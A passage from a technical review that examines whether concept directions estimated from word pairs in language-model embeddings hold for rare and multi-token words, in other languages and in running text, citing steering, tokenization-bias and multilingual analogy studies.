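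Antoniak and Mimno also shuffled the partners in their word pairs. With the correct gender pairs, one direction accounted for much more of the variation among the difference vectors than any other, but after shuffling, no direction stood out. For social class, with pairs such as richest and poorest, the shuffled pairs had a stronger main direction than the correct ones. This fits the results of Fournier and colleagues. Pairs can agree because of where the two groups of words lie, whether or not the partners belong together.

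Antoniak and Mimno didn't compare their lists with human ratings, so we don't know whether the best-scoring lists were also the most accurate.

### Human judgments

Agreement within a list suggests that the list is reliable, meaning that another sample of similar words would give a similar result. *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (2026) proposes a new measure of reliability. But a reliable list can still measure the wrong thing, so it also matters whether coherent lists match what people think.

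The most direct evidence comes from Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022), in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*. They started with 723 contrasts between opposite groups of adjectives, such as beautiful and ugly, and for each one subtracted the average vector of one group from that of the other. To measure consistency, they left out one adjective at a time and computed the cosine between its vector and the direction built from the remaining adjectives, setting the sign so that a positive cosine meant the adjective fell on the correct side.

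The study compared five ways of getting the vectors. One used GloVe, which has a single vector per word. The other four used BERT, an older language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. Two of these took sentences at random, and two favored sentences in which BERT gave an adjective's synonyms a higher probability than its antonyms. One method of each type also standardized the vectors, so that every dimension had the same average and spread.

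For 11 groups of occupations, such as sports or science, three students then ranked the methods by which had found the most closely related adjectives. In a second experiment, Lucy and colleagues replaced the name of each occupation with "person", so that only the rest of the sentence could reveal the occupation. In the table, 1 is the best possible rank.

| Method | Consistency | Rank, occupations | Rank, "person" |
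|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, selected sentences, standardized | 0.133 | 1.97 | 2.15 |
| BERT, random sentences, standardized | 0.111 | 2.64 | 2.49 |
| BERT, selected sentences | 0.101 | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| GloVe | 0.101 | 3.49 | not tested |
| BERT, random sentences | 0.084 | 3.58 | 2.70 |

The more consistent methods ranked higher in both experiments. Lucy and colleagues take this as a sign that more consistent methods tend to agree better with human judgment, and the result is evidence in favor of coherence.

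This is limited support for filtering word pairs, though. The comparison is between five methods, not coherent and incoherent lists made with the same method, and standardizing the vectors could have improved both consistency and rank without one causing the other. Most of the differences in the "person" experiment are well within the margin of error. The students also judged only whether the adjectives were related to the occupations, not whether they were accurate. "Unhealthy" was a leading description of health occupations, presumably because doctors treat sick people, and it could get a good rank for relatedness while being wrong about doctors.

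Before this comparison, Lucy and colleagues had dropped every contrast where either group of adjectives fell on the wrong side on average. GloVe's worst failures included east and west, while BERT also did poorly on lower-class and upper-class. Ranking the dropped contrasts too would have tested more directly whether inconsistent directions match human judgment less closely.

Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, built directions by combining the difference vectors of word pairs with human ratings of where words fall on scales such as size, danger and formality. These directions predicted the properties markedly better than word pairs alone, especially where the pairs had done badly. The ratings evidently contained information that the pairs lacked, which no measure of agreement among the pairs could have supplied.

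### Right angles to other concepts

Another common check is whether a direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions of unrelated concepts. Random concepts can pass this check too, an objection that Lee and colleagues credit to Golechha and Nandi (2024).

The test is easy to pass. Park and colleagues' 27 concepts can be paired in 351 ways. If all 27 directions were random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, a typical cosine between two of them would be about 0.016, and the largest of the 351 would probably be around 0.05. A chart of these cosines would show almost perfect separation.

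Overlap between the directions of related concepts is better evidence, because random vectors don't produce it. Under the causal inner product, English⇒French overlaps strongly with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish, which also involve French, but hardly at all with German⇒Spanish. The verb concepts overlap with one another too.

Filtering makes the right-angle test even easier to pass because it shortens the lists. Suppose the true directions of two concepts have a cosine of 0.5. At the hypothetical noise level used earlier to illustrate the precision of short lists, a direction estimated from 50 pairs has a cosine of 0.91 with the true one, so the cosine between the two estimates would be about 0.5 × 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.41. With 11 pairs each, the cosine with the true direction falls to 0.72, and the cosine between the estimates falls to 0.26. The concepts would therefore look more separate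 even if the filter had removed no contamination.

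## Does the direction hold for rare words and words of several tokens?

The words that a single-token filter removes, such as "baroness" and "princess", are rarer than the words it keeps, and the tokenizer splits them into several tokens. Either difference could make a direction fail for these words. If models encode gender less regularly for rare words, a direction estimated from common words describes only part of the vocabulary. If the direction fails only because a split word has no unembedding vector, the model may still encode the word's gender in the usual way, but outside the unembedding matrix.

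Several recent studies offer evidence about rare words or words of several tokens, but none tests a word-pair direction. They suggest that splitting a word into tokens does fairly little damage once a model has processed the whole word. Rarity is a more serious concern, but perhaps only for words much rarer than the ones the filter removes.

### Rare facts and linear maps

The best evidence on rarity concerns factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 of these in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They dropped one, between landmarks and their continents, because the answer was Antarctica 74 per cent of the time. They used three models with public training text, so they could count how often the two terms of each fact occurred together.

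For each relation, they looked for a single linear map. Let s be the model's internal state in a middle layer when it reaches the end of a subject, such as "Miles Davis". Let o be the final state from which it predicts the object, such as "trumpet". The map is

o ≈ Ws + b

where the matrix W and the vector b are the same for every musician. To estimate W, Merullo and colleagues took eight examples, measured how a small change in s changes o in each, and averaged the results.

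A good map should make it possible to change the model's answer. One edit changed the state for Miles Davis so that, according to the map, the answer should be "guitar". The edit works if the model then answers "guitar". A relation's causality score is the share of such edits that work.

The scores depended strongly on frequency. In OLMo-7B, the correlation between a relation's causality score and the average number of times its subjects and objects occurred together was 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for the objects alone. Scores averaged above 0.9 once a relation passed about 1,000 co-occurrences per fact in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. OLMo-1B is by far the smallest of the three, so larger models may need fewer examples, but three models aren't enough to establish that.

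Merullo and colleagues also tested the OLMo models at eight points during training. Even very early in training, relations that had passed the threshold had good maps, so the quality of the maps depended on how many examples a model had seen rather than on how far its training had progressed.

A model can also get facts right without a good map. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 per cent of the time, but the causality score for that relation was only 44 per cent. Stars and their constellations occurred together about 21 times on average. By analogy, a model might use "marchioness" correctly in a sentence even if the word's gender doesn't lie along the direction that works for "queen".

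Earlier work on these maps used only examples that the model answered correctly, on the assumption that a map can't exist before the model has learned the facts. Merullo and colleagues fitted maps to sets of examples that were all correct, half correct or all wrong, and found no considerable difference in quality. The filter was therefore unnecessary for the relations they could test, which were those where OLMo-7B made enough mistakes.

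### From facts to word pairs

A linear map is more flexible than a concept direction. If o = Ws + b, the difference between the two vectors is

o − s = (W − I)s + b

where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. The difference is the same for every pair if W equals I, and then b is the shared difference vector. In general, it varies with s. Suppose W doubles every vector and b is zero. The map is perfect, but each difference is then equal to s itself, so the differences point wherever the subjects do. A relation can therefore have a good map and no common direction, and the frequency that is enough for a map may not be enough for a direction.

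The thresholds are also averages over whole relations. A relation with ten facts averages 1,000 co-occurrences whether each fact has 1,000 or one has 9,100 and the other nine have 100 each. So the study can't show the frequency at which a single fact or word pair stops following the common pattern.

The correlation that Merullo and colleagues found also doesn't separate rarity from splitting, since rare names are more likely to split into several tokens. Splitting alone can't prevent a good map, because names like Miles Davis always take at least two tokens, but it could still explain part of the correlation. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim about frequency, which would require retraining models on altered text. For eight commonsense relations, such as the color of a fruit's skin, the correlation fell to 0.42. They suggest that co-occurrence may be a poor measure of how often a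 text expresses such relations. It may also be a poor measure for gender or tense.

If the thresholds carry over to word pairs, the token filter probably removes many pairs that occur in the training text often enough for a model to represent them linearly. OLMo's training text has about 2 trillion tokens. If "baroness" made up one token in a million, it would be far too rare for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but would still occur 2 million times. It would reach 1,000 co-occurrences with "baron" if the two words shared a passage only once in every 2,000 occurrences of "baroness", and they probably do so much more often. Pairs like "marquis" and "marchioness" may be too rare, but checking this would require a count in the training text.

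### What splitting does to a word's probability

Splitting causes trouble in unembedding space for a reason that has nothing to do with how well a model has learned the word. When both words are single tokens, the context affects their relative probability only through one difference vector. For "prince" and "princess" in LLaMA-2, the corresponding formula has two parts:

log [P(princess | x) / P(prince | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(prin) − γ(prince)) + log P(cess | x, prin)

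The first part resembles the usual formula, but it uses the vector for a word fragment. The second part depends on a new context vector, which the model computes after writing "prin", so no single difference of unembedding vectors can describe both parts. If the two words start with the same token, as emperor and empress may, the choice between them depends entirely on later tokens.

A perfect model would give "princess" the same probability whether it wrote the word as one token or two. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) measures how far real models depart from this ideal.

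Words inside the vocabulary are more frequent than words outside it, so the researchers couldn't just compare the two groups. Instead they used the order in which byte-pair encoding adds items to a vocabulary. With a limit of 32,000, the items ranked 31,900 and 32,100 are almost equally frequent, but only the first has its own token. If a string's probability changes smoothly with its rank, a jump at the limit must come from having a token. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design and use it, for example, to compare students who narrowly passed an exam with students who narrowly failed.

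For a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, and strings just outside had −10.60. The difference of 2.88 makes a string about 17 times as probable when it has its own token. For a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. The gap between one-token and two-token strings shrank sharply at the start of training and then slowly grew.

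The probabilities of split strings also varied more between contexts. This can make steering a misleading test of a concept direction on split words. Suppose steering towards female raises the probability of "queen" from 1 to 10 per cent and that of "princess" from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The direction has worked equally well for both words, with a tenfold increase, but "princess" may still not be among the model's top answers. If the test counts only top answers, the direction will seem to have failed for "princess", when the word was at a disadvantage because of the tokenizer.

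Lesci and colleagues measured probabilities, not directions, in English models much smaller than LLaMA-2-7B. They found that splitting a word into several tokens affects the probability a model assigns to it, even at equal frequency, but their results don't show that splitting changes how the model encodes the word's gender or tense.

### How models rebuild a word

A word of several tokens has no vector of its own at the model's input or output, but the model may form one in the layers between. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for such vectors in LLaMA-2-7B, the model that Park and colleagues used.

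They artificially split single-token words, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the model's internal state at the last piece with the input vector of every token in the vocabulary. If the nearest vector was the one for "cats", the model had rebuilt the word. This happened for more than 80 per cent of words at layer 15 of 32, and for 93.2 per cent in at least one layer. The match became worse in the later layers, possibly because the model was by then computing its prediction of the next token.

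Words that the tokenizer itself splits have no input vector of their own to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the internal state from the word's last token into a prompt for repeating a word. States from layers 5 to 7 led the model to write out the correct word 64 per cent of the time. For 77.4 per cent of the words, the state from at least one layer worked.

The words in the second experiment are generally rarer, but the two experiments also used different tests, so the difference between 93.2 and 77.4 can't be attributed to rarity alone. Repeating a word from a single inserted vector may be harder than matching it to a list.

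The model also seems to use the rebuilt word. Given the names of countries, LLaMA-2-7B named the capital correctly 95 per cent of the time. Accuracy was still 88 per cent when Kaplan and colleagues split each name into two pieces. It fell to 41 per cent when they then removed the few internal updates that carried the whole name, in about 5 per cent of the layers. Removing the same number of random updates reduced it only to 74 per cent.

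Their last experiment comes closest to testing whether something estimated from single-token words also works for words split into several tokens. For each layer, they fitted a rotation that maps the internal states of single-token words to those words' unembedding vectors. They applied it to the internal states of split words to get unembedding vectors for them, and did the same for input vectors. They then briefly trained the new vectors, added the words to the vocabulary, and measured how often the model predicted them correctly. The table compares the results with those of the original model and of a simpler method that averages the vectors of a word's pieces.

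| Text | Original model | Average of the pieces | Rebuilt words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 32.2% | 17.8% | 28.4% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 28.0% | 17.1% | 25.9% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 41.3% | 11.9% | 41.4% |

These figures count a prediction as correct if the model chose either the new token or the first piece of the old spelling. By that measure, the rebuilt vectors almost matched the original model, while the averages did much worse. On English Wikipedia, the model chose the new token only 17.1 per cent of the time with the rebuilt vectors, compared with 7.1 per cent with the averages.

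Kaplan and colleagues added only words that the model could repeat from an internal state, so the result doesn't cover words that failed that test. Among the words that passed, a map fitted to single-token words was useful for words split into several tokens, which is encouraging. The result is also a reason not to fill gaps in a list of pairs with the average of a word's tokens.

### Telling split words apart

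*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives newer and stronger evidence that splitting a word into several tokens preserves its identity. The study uses 800 words that are single tokens in five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each word has a reference direction, computed from its unembedding vector, that represents the word inside the model.

They then split each word into pieces, for example "airport" into "air" and "port". Each prompt contained an instruction to remember one of the split words, followed by a neutral sentence about Paris. They built the word's vector from the model's internal states during that sentence, after the model had read the whole word. They used 300 words to decide how to combine these states and tested the method on the other 500.

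The new vector was closest to the correct reference direction for 98.0 to 99.8 per cent of the test words, depending on the model. Using only the first token gave the correct match for 29.0 to 58.2 per cent, and averaging the tokens did so for 23.4 to 66.8 per cent. Gong and colleagues also report that their method distinguishes concepts that begin with the same token, such as "black hole" and "black coffee", and pairs like emperor and empress may need a method that can do this.

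They also showed that the vectors can change what a model writes. In one of their prompts, the model has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unstated concept is "black hole". They replaced the unstated concept's vector with that of another concept. In 15.7 to 59.4 per cent of trials, the answer that fits the other concept entered the model's top ten and the original answer dropped out. With random vectors, this happened in at most 1.6 per cent of trials.

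Each swap was similar to steering with a difference vector, but it used the vectors of the two concepts involved. A concept direction also requires the difference between "baron" and "baroness" to point the same way as the difference between "king" and "queen". Recognizing a word among 500 others is an easier test, because a vector could be close enough to "princess" to identify the word even if its gender component is too small or points slightly the wrong way.

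The 500 words are also common, since all five vocabularies contain them. Splitting a common word changes its tokens without making it rare, so the result helps separate the effect of splitting from the effect of rarity. It provides little evidence about words that are both rare and split.

### The case of maroon

The color maroon shows what can go wrong when a fragment stands in for a word. de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, steered Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about images. To make it answer that a yellow taxi is pink, they subtract the unembedding vector of "yellow" from that of "pink". They then work out which change to the representation of the image would push the answer in that direction. If J describes how small changes in the image representation affect the model's final state, the steering direction is

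δ = Jᵀ(γ(pink) − γ(yellow))

This is the difference vector of a single word pair, carried back from the model's output to its input.

This model's vocabulary has no single token for "maroon", so the method uses the vector for the word's first token, "mar". Steering towards maroon at the standard strength failed in all 19 attempts. The model answered "brown" for 11 of the objects.

The average success rate for colors that de Senneville and colleagues did not use to estimate J was 25.2 per cent. At that rate, 19 failures in a row would happen by chance only about 0.4 per cent of the time. So maroon was almost certainly harder than the average color, but splitting may not be the only reason. The word "maroon" is also rarer than most color names, and the color looks similar to brown. Comparing several split colors with equally rare single-token colors would help separate these explanations.

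The study also contains a rough test of transfer from common concepts to less common ones. De Senneville and colleagues estimated J from images of the four colors with the most examples in their dataset. Steering towards those colors succeeded 83.5 per cent of the time, against 25.2 per cent for the 27 others. For materials, shapes and activities, the success rate was also about 40 to 45 percentage points lower for the less common concepts. Rarity could explain part of the gap, but the estimate of J also didn't use the less common colors, some of their names may be split into several tokens, and many are shades that are easy to confuse with a more common color.

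Phrases have the same problem as split words. The method can't distinguish "riding horse" from "riding bike", because both begin with the token "riding". A different version uses a yes-or-no question, such as whether a man is riding a horse, and the vectors for "yes" and "no". It can handle phrases because it doesn't need a vector for the concept's name. Across 570 attributes, steering with this version changed the answer to the intended one 89.5 per cent of the time. The failure with maroon may therefore come from the method rather than from how the model represents the color.

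### The missing experiment

None of these experiments estimates a concept direction from common, single-token pairs and then tests it on pairs with rare words or words split into several tokens. Such a test seems feasible. A researcher would have to either read every word's vector from inside the model, at the same layer and from similar sentences, or represent a split word by the vectors of all its tokens together, as Valois and colleagues do.

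The researcher would estimate the direction from half of the common pairs, then compute how closely it aligns with three other groups: the other half of the common pairs, that same half after artificial splitting, and rare pairs that the tokenizer splits anyway. Suppose the average cosines were 0.30, 0.27 and 0.15. Splitting would then account for a drop of 0.03, and the further drop of 0.12 would be associated with rarity. This division is only approximate, because artificial splitting may lower the cosine more than the tokenizer's own splitting does. A model has often seen "prin" followed by "cess" but rarely "ca" followed by "ts".

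If the cosines of individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between the mean cosines of two groups of 25 pairs has a standard error of about 0.03. A drop of 0.12 would then be easy to detect, but the drop of 0.03 would be too small to detect between groups of different words. Because the artificially split pairs contain the same words as the unsplit ones, the researcher could compare each pair's cosine before and after splitting, which removes most of the variation between words.

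A low score for the rare pairs could still mean either that rare words encode the concept weakly or inconsistently, or that they encode it consistently in a different direction. The researcher could distinguish these explanations by estimating a second direction from half of the rare pairs and testing it on the other half. If the second direction works, the common pairs gave a direction that doesn't cover rare words. If it fails, adding rare pairs to the original list would mostly have added noise.

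Common gender pairs are mostly family words and rare ones are mostly titles, so a drop in the cosine could come from the kind of word rather than its frequency. Verbs would be a better first test because English has enough regular verbs at every level of frequency to match common and rare ones for meaning.

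## Does the direction hold in other languages and in running text?

Pairs of rare words would test a direction on more of the vocabulary, but they would still be isolated words. Park and colleagues also tested two of their directions on text, using French⇒Spanish to sort Wikipedia passages and male⇒female to change the model's next word after a short prompt. Both experiments worked, but each used text that had been separately filtered.

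### Sorting French from Spanish

The French⇒Spanish direction comes from 35 single-token pairs, such as année and año. To test it, Park and colleagues took 218 French and 214 Spanish passages of random length from Wikipedia. They computed the model's context vector at the end of each passage and multiplied it by the direction. In theory the result should be negative for French and positive for Spanish, and their chart shows this pattern. For comparison, they tried the male⇒female direction, which didn't separate the two languages.

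This result is evidence that a direction estimated from isolated words can also hold in running text. The passages weren't translations of one another, so the result doesn't depend on matching them carefully.

Language is probably one of the easiest concepts to carry over from word pairs to running text. A Spanish article stays in Spanish, so nearly every passage gives the model strong evidence about the language of the next word. When the evidence is that strong, even a poor direction can separate French passages from Spanish ones. Suppose French passages average −3 and Spanish passages +3 along the true direction, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The true direction would then sort 99.9 per cent of them correctly. A direction 60 degrees away would have averages of −1.5 and +1.5 and would still sort 93 per cent correctly.

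Each passage also had to stop just before a word that is in the translation dictionary and is a single token in LLaMA-2, such as musique or música. LLaMA-2 probably splits many French and Spanish words into several tokens, because most of its training text is English. The test excludes every passage that would stop before a split word.

### Fifteen prompts about kings

Sorting passages shows that the context vector contains information about language, but not that the model uses this information when it writes. Lee and colleagues point out that only an intervention, such as steering, can support the second claim.

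For their steering experiment, Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 for prompts that "king" should complete, and discarded those where LLaMA-2 didn't rank "king" first. Most of the 15 prompts they printed are about monarchs, as in "He wore a crown, signifying he was the", but two are about lions and one is about playing cards. Adding the male⇒female steering vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" and left the choice between "king" and "King" unchanged, as the theory predicts.

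The 15 prompts amount to a single measurement, because this kind of steering changes the odds of "queen" against "king" by exactly the same amount in every context. If king and queen were also among the 11 pairs that define the direction, which seems likely, that measurement doesn't come from a held-out pair.

Which word ranks first does depend on the prompt. Park and colleagues show the five most likely words for three of the prompts. After "Long live the", a capitalized "Queen" ranks first at the lowest strength and "queen" at all higher ones. After the prompt about a prince who matured, "queen" ranks first at the two highest strengths. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "woman" ranks first at those two strengths and "queen" second.

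The filter on prompts could matter here. If "king" is the model's top prediction, a royal title is already likely, and "queen" may rank close behind. After "Long live the", "Queen" and "queen" ranked third and fourth before any steering. In a prompt about plumbing, steering would multiply the odds of "queen" against "king" by the same factor, but both words would be too unlikely to reach the top five.

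Seven of the 15 prompts also describe a man, through words such as "he", "Arthur" or "prince". Steering makes "queen" more likely even after "A male sovereign who reigns over a kingdom is a", where it would make the sentence false. The vector changes the gender of the next word without changing the gender of the person in the sentence. A better list of word pairs wouldn't fix this, because the method acts only on the final context vector.

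### English pairs with no equivalent

Under the strict definition of a direction, male⇒female should work for the French roi and reine as well as for king and queen. Park and colleagues steered only English prompts, so their results don't test this. Testing it requires word pairs in other languages, which several groups have produced by translating the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), the source of most of Park and colleagues' English pairs.

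*„Mann“ is to “Donna” as「国王」is to « Reine »* (Mickus, Calò and colleagues, 2023) adapted all 40 relations for Dutch, French, German, Italian, Mandarin and Spanish, and *IceBATS* (Friðriksdóttir, Daníelsson and colleagues, 2022) did the same for Icelandic. Both teams had to replace whole relations that don't exist in the target language or take more than one word to express.

| Language | English relation | Problem | Replacement |
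|---|---|---|---|
| French, Italian, Spanish | adjective⇒comparative (cute, cuter) | the comparative takes two words, as in *plus jolie* | masculine and feminine adjectives |
| French, Italian, Spanish | noun⇒noun + -less (arm, armless) | no productive suffix | adjectives in *-el* (French), diminutives (Italian, Spanish) |
| Mandarin | all ten relations of inflection | Mandarin grammar differs too much from English | none |
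| Icelandic | animal⇒shelter (fox, den) | the names are too similar or too rare | countries and their people |
| Icelandic | adjective⇒superlative | the least common form of Icelandic adjectives | comparatives, separately for each gender |

Translating the word pairs filters them again. French has very few one-word comparatives, so an English comparative direction can't be tested on single French words. Only concepts that both languages express in single words remain, and these may be the ones the model represents most similarly in the two languages.

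The replacements can also change what a concept means. French speakers use *chanceux* for a lucky man and *chanceuse* for a lucky woman, but French adjectives also agree with the grammatical gender of nouns for objects, which have no sex. An English male⇒female direction could therefore fail on French adjectives and still work for gender in the English sense. Mickus and colleagues criticize an earlier French test set for mixing grammatical and social gender.

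The relation between male and female words survived in all seven languages, so it would be a good concept for a first test of transfer. Examples include *roi* and *reine* (king and queen) in French, *leone* and *leonessa* (lion and lioness) in Italian, and *karl* and *kona* (man and woman) in Icelandic.

### Single words that don't translate

In *MultiLexBATS*, Gromann, Gonçalo Oliveira and colleagues (2024) translated word pairs from ten meaning relations, such as synonyms, opposites and parts of things, into 15 languages. Unlike Mickus and colleagues, they aligned the translations with the English words and labeled every word that had no equivalent. Of the 5,866 English target words (the second word in each pair), translators found no equivalent for 10 in French, 36 in German and 98 in Croatian.

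Some of these gaps are errors in the English list. For example, BATS includes "gun" as a part of a car and "fox" as a type of domestic animal, so dropping these pairs corrects the list. Other gaps are culture-specific terms such as "mourning ring", and dropping them narrows what the list covers. The label "no translation" covers both kinds.

Merged words were much more common than missing ones. French had only 10 gaps, but for 778 target words the translators repeated a translation they had already used for the same source word. In German, the car parts "horn" and "hooter" are both *Hupe*. If a researcher used both pairs to estimate an English⇒German direction, *Hupe* would count twice. For a relation such as exact synonyms, the two words of a pair can even become the same word, so their difference vector is zero.

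In *Validation of the Bigger Analogy Test Set Translation*, Garabík, Ostroški Anić and colleagues checked the Croatian, Lithuanian and Slovak versions of the test set. Some English words could only be translated as phrases. For example, "cobwebby" became "covered by cobwebs" in Slovak, and the Lithuanian for "bittersweet" takes four words. A single-token filter would remove such pairs however large the vocabulary was. Other translations were single words that hardly occur even in very large collections of text, especially names for parts of things.

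The number of gaps is a poor measure of how far a language is from English. Garabík and colleagues explain that the Croatian translation was unfinished when they counted and the Slovak translators left some words blank on purpose. They attribute the differences in accuracy between the initial translations mainly to the translators' effort and approach, not to the languages.

### Comparing accuracy across languages

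Most of these groups also measured how well models solve analogies in each language. The usual method takes the difference vector of one pair, adds it to the first word of another pair, and checks whether the word nearest the result is the right answer. This tests whether a relation has a consistent direction within a language, but not whether the English direction works in that language.

The choice of relations affects the results a lot. With fastText, a set of word vectors that uses the letter sequences inside words, Mickus and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 31.6 per cent for English and 17.3 per cent for Mandarin. The English figure is higher because it includes inflection, where accuracy is 77.3 per cent, while the Mandarin test has no inflection. On the other three types of relation, English averages 16.4 per cent, slightly below Mandarin. This comparison is still imperfect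 because several of the Mandarin relations are replacements.

Friðriksdóttir and colleagues report average accuracies of about 42 to 43 per cent on their Icelandic test, compared with 22 to 29 per cent in the original English study. This doesn't show that Icelandic has more regular directions than English, because several of their choices could have raised the scores. They adjusted their models' settings to score well on the test, trained some models on text with every word reduced to its dictionary form, and chose mostly words that are neither very rare nor very common. About 60 per cent of the words occur between 101 and 10,000 times in a corpus of 1.5 billion words.

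People find some of these relations difficult too. Mickus and colleagues asked two trained linguists per language to solve a sample of the analogies. Averaged over the languages, 92 per cent of their answers for inflection matched the list of accepted answers, but only 49 per cent did for dictionary relations such as synonyms. A model may therefore fail on dictionary relations in a new language because the list is too short.

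### Script and share of training data

Languages that use a different script from English often have less training text, so it's hard to tell whether the script or the lack of text causes a low score. Gromann and colleagues provide some evidence on both. They asked BLOOM, an open multilingual model, to complete analogies written as sentences in each language. It scored between 34 and 41 per cent on English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, which they name as the languages in its training data.

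Among the other languages, the eight that use the Latin alphabet and have complete translations scored 19 per cent on average, ranging from 13 for Lithuanian to 28 for Italian. Italian may have benefited from its similarity to French and Spanish. Greek scored 16 per cent, higher than Lithuanian despite its different alphabet, and Hebrew scored 11. Being in the training data therefore made a bigger difference than the script, at least in this small sample.

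Gromann and colleagues came closest to testing transfer from English, by mixing two languages in one prompt. The first half gave an English example, such as "apple is to fruit", and in the second half the model had to fill in the missing word in another language. They tested mBERT and XLM-R, two older models trained on about 100 languages. The table gives the accuracy when the prompt also contained five solved examples.

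| From English to | Script | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Latin | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| German | Latin | 9.2% | 5.8% |
| Albanian | Latin | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Hebrew | Hebrew | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Bambara | Latin | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Greek | Greek | 0.1% | 3.2% |

Bambara, a language of Mali, uses Latin letters, but neither model had trained on it, and it scored about as low as Hebrew. A shared script therefore isn't enough for relations to carry over from English. Greek almost completely failed in mBERT but did better than Hebrew in XLM-R, which has more than twice as many tokens in its vocabulary. The failure in mBERT is therefore better evidence about that model than about whether relations carry over from English to Greek.

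All of the scores are low, partly because the scoring accepted only one answer, while the tests within a single language accepted several. "Dog is to animal" has many reasonable completions in French, for example.

Scores here also depend on which analogies are tested. On 150 analogies per relation, mBERT with five examples scored 23 per cent in English and 22 per cent in German. On a smaller set of 30 per relation, which Gromann and colleagues restricted to analogies available in all 15 languages, the English score rose to 36 per cent and the German score fell to 10. These changes are larger than one would expect from the smaller sample alone. The restriction may have selected analogies that are easier in English and harder in German.

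### A direct test of transfer

These studies test analogies within a language or across a prompt. A researcher could test an English direction directly by computing its cosine with the difference vectors of French pairs, such as *roi* and *reine* or *frère* and *sœur*. They would need to compare these cosines with those for a direction estimated from other French pairs.

Suppose the French pairs have an average cosine of 0.12 with the English direction and 0.30 with the French one. French gender then has a consistent direction that the English pairs only partly capture. If both values are 0.12, the low cosine has a cause other than the choice of English pairs. The French vectors may be noisy because the model was trained on less French, or the French pairs may not share a direction.

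In a model like LLaMA-2, the single-token filter would probably leave few French pairs for this test, so researchers would have to read the vectors from inside the model, as in the proposed test with rare words.

### Words that change in a sentence

Even an unambiguous word can give the wrong impression of a sentence when read in isolation. Braun gives the example "Not too bad actually", which is mildly positive despite the word "bad". An ambiguity filter wouldn't help, because "bad" has its ordinary meaning here and "not too" reverses it. Truthfulness is a property of the whole sentence, so no pair of words can isolate it. In "The world is flat", for example, no single word is false.

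The method of Park and colleagues partly avoids this problem because it applies a direction to the context vector, which depends on all the preceding text. After "Not too bad", the context vector can make cheerful words more likely even though the vector for "bad" is unchanged. But the direction may miss any part of the concept that shows up only in sentences.

Lee and colleagues use gender to illustrate this. Park and colleagues treat gender as the difference between words like "king" and "queen". Templeton and colleagues (2024), who studied Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, looked at gender bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question, and …". Both features concern gender, but evidence that a model represents one as a direction isn't evidence about the other.

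The formula for word pairs shows how the two features are related. The model's choice of pronoun after the nurse sentence depends on

λ(x)·(γ(she) − γ(he))

If the difference in log probability between "she" and "he" is 1.4, "she" is about four times as likely as "he". If the two words differ along the male⇒female direction, that direction will reflect the model's prediction that the nurse is a woman. But it will give a similar value after "My sister is a nurse, and", where "she" is correct. The direction measures which gender the model predicts, and can't be used to distinguish a stereotype from information in the text. To measure bias, a researcher would need to compare sentences that don't indicate the person's gender.

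No list of male and female word pairs would contain "nurse", because the word has no counterpart of the other sex. The pair method itself excludes words that are only associated with a gender before any filter is applied, so relaxing the token or ambiguity filter wouldn't bring them back.

### One word alone or ten sentences

Mickus and colleagues measured how much sentence context helps mBERT on an analogy test. They ran the test with vectors for each word on its own, and again with vectors averaged over ten sentences from the web containing the word. The table gives the accuracy, first with vectors averaged over all layers of the model and then over the last four.

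| Language | Word alone, all layers | Ten sentences, all layers | Word alone, last four | Ten sentences, last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.4% | 19.5% | 8.4% | 22.3% |
| Italian | 10.2% | 17.8% | 6.1% | 20.8% |
| Dutch | 8.2% | 13.2% | 4.6% | 13.6% |
| Spanish | 7.4% | 13.3% | 4.6% | 14.8% |
| German | 7.3% | 12.3% | 3.3% | 13.4% |
| French | 4.9% | 8.9% | 2.9% | 11.6% |
| Mandarin | 22.0% | 23.1% | 12.0% | 19.0% |

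For the European languages, using sentences instead of isolated words raised the accuracy across all layers by 45 to 82 per cent of its original value, and by even more in the last four layers. The word pairs and the model were the same, so someone who tested only isolated words could easily have blamed the pairs for a problem with the method of obtaining the vectors.

The improvement may not come entirely from context, because the vectors for isolated words also included the markers that mBERT adds at the start and end of its input. The result is a reason to be cautious about isolated words in general, but it doesn't measure the error in Park and colleagues' directions, since these vectors aren't unembedding vectors.

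Mandarin is the exception, with almost no gain across all layers. Mickus and colleagues suspect this is because its spelling is regular. Mandarin often forms related words by adding the same character, so the model can find the relation without much help from a sentence.

In Mandarin, the same model's accuracy was only 2 per cent when it was prompted to complete the analogies as written sentences, compared with 23 per cent for the vectors from ten sentences. In German, putting quotation marks around the words raised the accuracy of such prompts from 7 to 12 per cent. A model can evidently contain a relation that a particular prompt fails to bring out, so a low score on a prompt is weak evidence against a direction.

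### Why steering can push the wrong way

Park and colleagues' 15 prompts couldn't give conflicting results, because the steering changed only the final context vector. Most steering is done in the middle of a model. Later layers then process the changed state together with the rest of the text, so the same vector can have different effects on different inputs.

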